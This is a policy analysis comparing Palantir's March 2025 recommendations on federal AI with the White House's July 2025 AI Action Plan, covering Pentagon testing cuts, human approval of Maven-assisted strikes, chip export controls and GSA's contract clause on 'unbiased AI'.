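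Responses to the request could propose safeguards, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, did so in comments sent a day before Palantir's. CDT's *AI Action Plan* (2025) bases much of its case on orders from Trump's first term, one of which required agencies to follow principles that included safety, civil rights and accountability. It asks for bias testing before and after deployment, stronger safeguards for uses that affect people's rights, and public notice and a way to appeal in high-risk cases. Under these proposals, the clinic in the Medicare example would learn that an AI system had affected its claim and could contest the result.

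CDT also wanted especially risky national security uses of AI to require approval from senior officials, and it wanted an independent oversight body within the executive branch with access to classified information. It expressed "deep alarm" at reports of how Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was using AI, while Palantir wanted to spread that department's anti-waste work across government. CDT's safeguards would take time and money. It showed limited interest in catastrophic risk, mentioning chemical and biological weapons briefly, asking that standards cover present harms as well, and opposing restrictions on openly downloadable models.

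### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Ten weeks after Palantir asked for more government testers, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's best-known testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) reduced it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

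The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports on a GAO audit. Staffing recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The office also closed its emerging technologies directorate, though it set up new units for cyber and space.

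GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but didn't confirm any case of this.

The public also lost access to the office's findings. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from members of Congress released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, doubts that the security reason given could override laws that require publication. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante had said the reports matter because the press and Congress read them, which puts pressure on everyone to fix what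 is wrong. Palantir's testing proposal doesn't include publishing any results.

Palantir didn't call for these cuts in its submission, and its request for trained testers runs counter to them. But the cuts show a weakness in relying on testers inside an agency. Congress had made DOT&E independent by statute, yet a two-page memo was enough to remove most of its staff. Palantir's proposed teams would be easier to cut, because it didn't ask for a law to protect them. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, but according to the letter, the Pentagon isn't complying.

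### Who approves a strike

All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), so the lack of a rule on strike approval matters a good deal. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision" and added, "That's the current set-up." In the same interview, republished by MyJoyOnline, he said the military is responsible for how it uses the software's output.

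How much that human does can vary a lot. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan (2026) says Palantir staff described a process in May 2026 in which a person approves a target and the software then connects the sensor that found it to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target through a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, said the system could adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law.

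A human is in the loop in each of these cases, but may have little time or information with which to disagree. Staffing is part of the reason. Spending ten minutes checking each of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the war in Iran would take about 167 hours, or seven people working for 24 hours. A military could assign enough people if it thought the checks were worth the delay.

Mosley has a point that elected governments and their armed forces, not a contractor, should decide how to use weapons. But Palantir was advising the government in March 2025 and could have suggested a minimum review before a strike or a record of who approved it and what they saw. The military would also have known from such a record whether it had used AI in a particular airstrike.

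The submission does not mention civilian casualties, although Palantir had argued in 2023 that AI could reduce harm to civilians by giving commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase alone doesn't prove that AI was responsible, and Maven has changed a lot since. By November 2026, Palantir had returned to the subject with a new focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

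## The submission compared with the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Three of Palantir's fourteen recommendations have a close match in the July plan, and five have a partial one. The other six are missing, including the 1% budget goal and stricter enforcement of FASA, which were probably worth the most to Palantir.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists policy actions under 30 headings. Many deal with subjects Palantir did not address, such as the electricity grid, chip factories, worker training and openly downloadable models. The actions are recommendations to federal agencies, and none has a completion date. In the table, "substantial" means the plan contains most of what Palantir asked for, and "partial" means it contains a narrower or weaker version.

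| Item | Palantir's recommendation | Nearest measure in the July plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Enforce FASA, review projects | A shared "toolbox" for choosing AI models | Absent |
| 1b | Speed up ATOs | A programme for passing AI tools between agencies | Absent |
| 1c | Use more OTAs for AI | OTAs as one way to fund manufacturing technology | Partial (barely) |
| 2a | Build T&E capacity | Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations, regular meetings on testing | Substantial |
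| 2b | Put privacy and data governance first | Secure computing for restricted federal data | Partial |
| 3a | Testbeds with each agency's data | Testbeds through the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Partial |
| 3b | Spend 1% of budgets on AI | Language models for all staff who could use them, no spending goal | Absent |
| 4a | Fund AI in C2 systems | Automation of priority Pentagon workflows | Partial |
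| 4b | Invest in healthcare data | Healthcare standards and testbeds, quality standards for biological data | Partial |
| 4c | Detect fraud with AI | None | Absent |
| 4d | Flagship projects in nine months | Pilots at agencies that serve the public, no deadline | Absent |
| 5a | Silicon Valley summit in 2025 | None | Absent |
| 5b | Enforce and update chip export controls | Chip location checks, closer monitoring, new controls on chipmaking parts | Substantial |
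| 5c | Develop AI with allies in line with American values | AI exports to allies, advocacy in international bodies | Substantial (in aim) |

Some of these verdicts are close, including the one on testing. The AI Action Plan recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI for their own missions. That covers most of Palantir's request, but the plan doesn't include the small in-house test teams or the minimum standard for a first release.

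The White House split Palantir's testbed idea into two recommendations, one for testbeds to try out AI in realistic settings and one for secure computing environments where approved users could work with restricted federal data. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would be responsible for both. A company that wanted to build a Medicare fraud detector would therefore have no assurance of getting Medicare's data, which Palantir's version was meant to provide.

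The Action Plan overlaps very little with Palantir's submission on other transaction authority (OTA). It mentions OTA once, in a passage about drones and robots, as one of several ways to fund manufacturing technology. This would not change how agencies buy software. On defence, the plan never mentions command systems or Maven, but it says that once the Pentagon has successfully automated a workflow, it should switch to the automated version permanently and as quickly as practicable. Palantir had asked for much the same thing for command systems.

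### Chips, allies and a summit

Palantir wanted strict limits on selling high-end AI chips to China, regular updates to the list of controlled technology, and a common approach with allies. It also proposed software that would use AI monitoring and analysis of suspicious trading patterns to catch smugglers who send chips through third countries. Palantir sells similar data analysis software, so it could have competed for the work.

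The White House was more specific about enforcement. It recommended exploring ways to verify where a chip is. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that such a chip isn't in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection can cause the same delay.

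The plan also includes closer work with intelligence agencies, more checks on buyers in high-risk countries, and controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Palantir had referred to "collaboration" with allies, but the White House was prepared to pressure them with tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made using American technology.

Neither document specifies which chips China should be able to buy, a question that turned out to matter more than the enforcement details. On 14 July 2025, nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia said the administration would let it resume selling China the H20, a chip it had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The same day, the Justice Department said it had broken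 up a network that had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

These policies can coexist, since licensing lets the government choose the buyer. The December decision also kept Nvidia's newest chips off limits, so the administration could still argue that it was withholding the "most advanced" chips, in Palantir's phrase. But Palantir's stated aim was to slow China's progress in AI, and taking a 25% share of the sales does little to achieve that.

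On values, the two documents share an aim but differ in method. Palantir wanted the United States to develop AI with its partners in NATO, the G7, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and similar groups. The White House mostly wanted to sell allies a complete American package of chips, models and applications, so they wouldn't come to depend on China. It also named the G7 among the international bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or had come under Chinese influence.

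In its March 2025 submission, Palantir proposed holding the next AI summit, after those in Britain, South Korea and France, in Silicon Valley before the end of 2025, partly to remind the Valley of its Cold War work for the military. Narendra Modi had already offered to host the next summit when he attended the Paris summit in February 2025, and India held it in New Delhi in February 2026.

### What the White House added on safety

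The White House went well beyond Palantir on the risks of the most capable models. It recommended that CAISI test whether frontier systems could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would also check foreign models for backdoors, meaning hidden ways to make a system misbehave. It would run the frontier tests "in partnership with" the developers, and the plan gives it no power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

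The plan also includes a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control of AI systems, and robustness against deliberate attempts to fool them. The White House's reason was that nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on one "where lives are at stake". Palantir didn't raise this concern, although it applies directly to the command systems for which the company wanted more money.

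On biosecurity, the White House focused on companies that make DNA to order. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on attestations. Suppliers would also share data, so that a suspicious customer turned away by one company couldn't just go to another.

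To improve incident response, the White House wanted to add AI to the government's cybersecurity playbooks and set up a centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems. These measures should help when an attacker corrupts a model or a critical system fails. They would do little for a clinic that a fraud detector wrongly flagged, because they concern security and continuity of service, not unfair decisions.

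The Action Plan left some of the same gaps as Palantir's submission. It didn't address who approves a military strike, or how a person could appeal against a decision made with AI. It moved away from addressing discrimination, asking NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks.

### Did Palantir shape the plan?

Palantir said in July 2025 that its recommendations had "helped shape the final plan". This is possible, but the texts of the submission and the plan are weak evidence for it.

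Palantir's submission and the plan's introduction both use the phrase "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Palantir and the White House could both have copied it from Trump's order of 23 January 2025, where it also appears.

The recommendations that best match the plan were also common ones. Many people in Washington wanted tougher chip enforcement and better testing, and the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, asked for several of the same things as Palantir. Officials had thousands of responses and could have found most of these ideas in many of them. A match on an idea that few others were likely to propose would be better evidence of Palantir's influence, but the plan does not include the 1% goal for every agency, the nine-month deadline or the Silicon Valley summit.

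Palantir also praised the plan for emphasising a preference for commercial items, but AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy containing all the recommended actions, doesn't mention such a preference, FASA or limits on custom development. The closest action is the toolbox, which the General Services Administration (GSA) would run so that any agency could choose from several models and customise them. Agencies would probably fill it with commercial models, but they could still build their own systems around those models.

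A more charitable reading is that Palantir had the administration's wider policy in mind. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) treats the plan and three executive orders issued with it as a push for rapid AI procurement across government. Three months earlier, Trump had also issued separate orders favoring commercial products.

Palantir may still have influenced officials through its lobbying, its contracts or its former employees in government. Drafts of the plan, or an account from someone who worked on it, could show whether it did.

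### What happened to the missing items

Policy outside the plan matched Palantir's procurement ideas more closely. Executive Order 14265, which Trump signed on 9 April 2025, directed the Pentagon to give commercial solutions first preference and to generally prefer OTAs. The order came less than four weeks after the submission, but Hegseth had moved policy in that direction with his software memo before Palantir wrote.

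Executive Order 14271, also from April, most closely matches Palantir's first recommendation. It invokes FASA and covers all agencies. It gave contracting officers 60 days to review their open solicitations for non-commercial products and apply for approval to continue. For later purchases, an agency that wants something non-commercial must also justify it to a senior official with market research. The order is less disruptive than Palantir's proposed review because it concentrates on purchases that agencies have yet to complete.

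These orders may explain why FASA is missing from the plan, since there was little need to recommend in July what Trump had already ordered in April. But they didn't end the argument, and Palantir was still fighting the Defense Intelligence Agency over custom software in the summer of 2026.

The Pentagon went further on 7 November 2025, when Hegseth announced an overhaul of its acquisition system to make commercial products the default. He said the department would accept an "85% solution" and improve it over time, which resembles Palantir's minimum standard for a first release. Congress then put parts of Wicker's FoRGED Act into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December. Both steps apply only to defence.

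Officials also worked on security approvals. On 24 March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the government's cloud security programme that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. The Pentagon started a fast track for software approvals that spring, and in September it published a new framework for managing cyber risk whose principles include automation and reciprocity. Palantir had asked for both automation and reciprocity, but its submission came only nine days before the FedRAMP 20x announcement, too late to have produced that programme.

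Fraud detection followed a similar course. On 20 March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another to find waste and fraud, but he didn't require them to use AI. The closest match to the flagship projects is the set of seven "pace-setting" AI projects that the Pentagon announced in January 2026, with first demonstrations due by July. All seven belong to one department, and neither they nor the orders set a 1% spending goal.

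### The dispute over "unbiased AI"

The plan did include one procurement measure that later caused trouble for Palantir. The White House recommended that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the day the plan was released, so the two documents set out the same policy and neither led to the other.

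The order sets out two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a White House budget office memo of 11 December, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply them. The stated purpose was reliable output "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas". GSA, which runs contracts that many agencies use to buy goods and services, then drafted a clause for suppliers of language models. It opened a revised draft to comment on 17 June 2026. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), says the clause is also meant to protect the data that agencies put into these systems.

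That aim is sensible, because an official who asks a chatbot about an unannounced policy has good reason not to want the supplier to train its next model on the question. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft banned training on government data and limited who could see that data. It also required suppliers to delete the data when a contract ended and to make a model's reasoning auditable.

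The neutrality terms were harder to work with. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, but in June GSA required them to ensure compliance. GSA could test a model at any time without notice, using benchmarks that it would reveal only if it took action against the contractor. A contractor that failed could lose the contract and have to pay to remove the system.

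Palantir asked GSA in August to withdraw the clause. Most industry groups wanted only revisions, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule*. Palantir argued that GSA lacked the authority to issue such a rule, and that the clause breached FASA by demanding more than standard commercial practice. It also warned that its government customers would turn to contracts outside GSA, which would undercut the administration's effort to centralise purchasing.

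Palantir's practical complaint was that it sells a platform and other companies make the models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes Palantir as calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's AI does. The complaint is largely fair, because Palantir can't retrain another company's model, and no contractor can prepare properly for a test it can't see. But the June draft listed system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and the documents a model consults among the possible sources of bias, and a platform provider may control both.

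The FASA argument is stronger against some parts of the clause than others. Under the rules that implement FASA, contracts for commercial products should, as far as practicable, include only clauses that match customary commercial practice or carry out a law or executive order. The neutrality terms carry out Executive Order 14319, so GSA has a good case for including them. GSA would have found it harder to defend terms that went beyond any order, such as one in the June draft that gave the government ownership of anything a contractor custom-built for it. Palantir made the argument in a public comment, which doesn't lead to a ruling.

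In March 2025 Palantir recommended access controls, deletion and later audits for government AI. GSA's June draft clause would have required suppliers to follow versions of all three, but Palantir wanted the whole clause removed. It had legal and practical grounds, but it could have followed its own advice on data protection by asking GSA to keep those parts.

GSA issued a softer clause at the end of September, effective 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it drops most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and GSA capped any removal costs they owe at 25% of the affected order. The government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital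 rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that she could not work out exactly what that phrase means.

Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw its AI contract clause and had asked for standard commercial terms since March 2025, but it got neither. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides a supplier's own terms of service where the two conflict. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and still has to put it through formal rulemaking, during which Palantir can object again.
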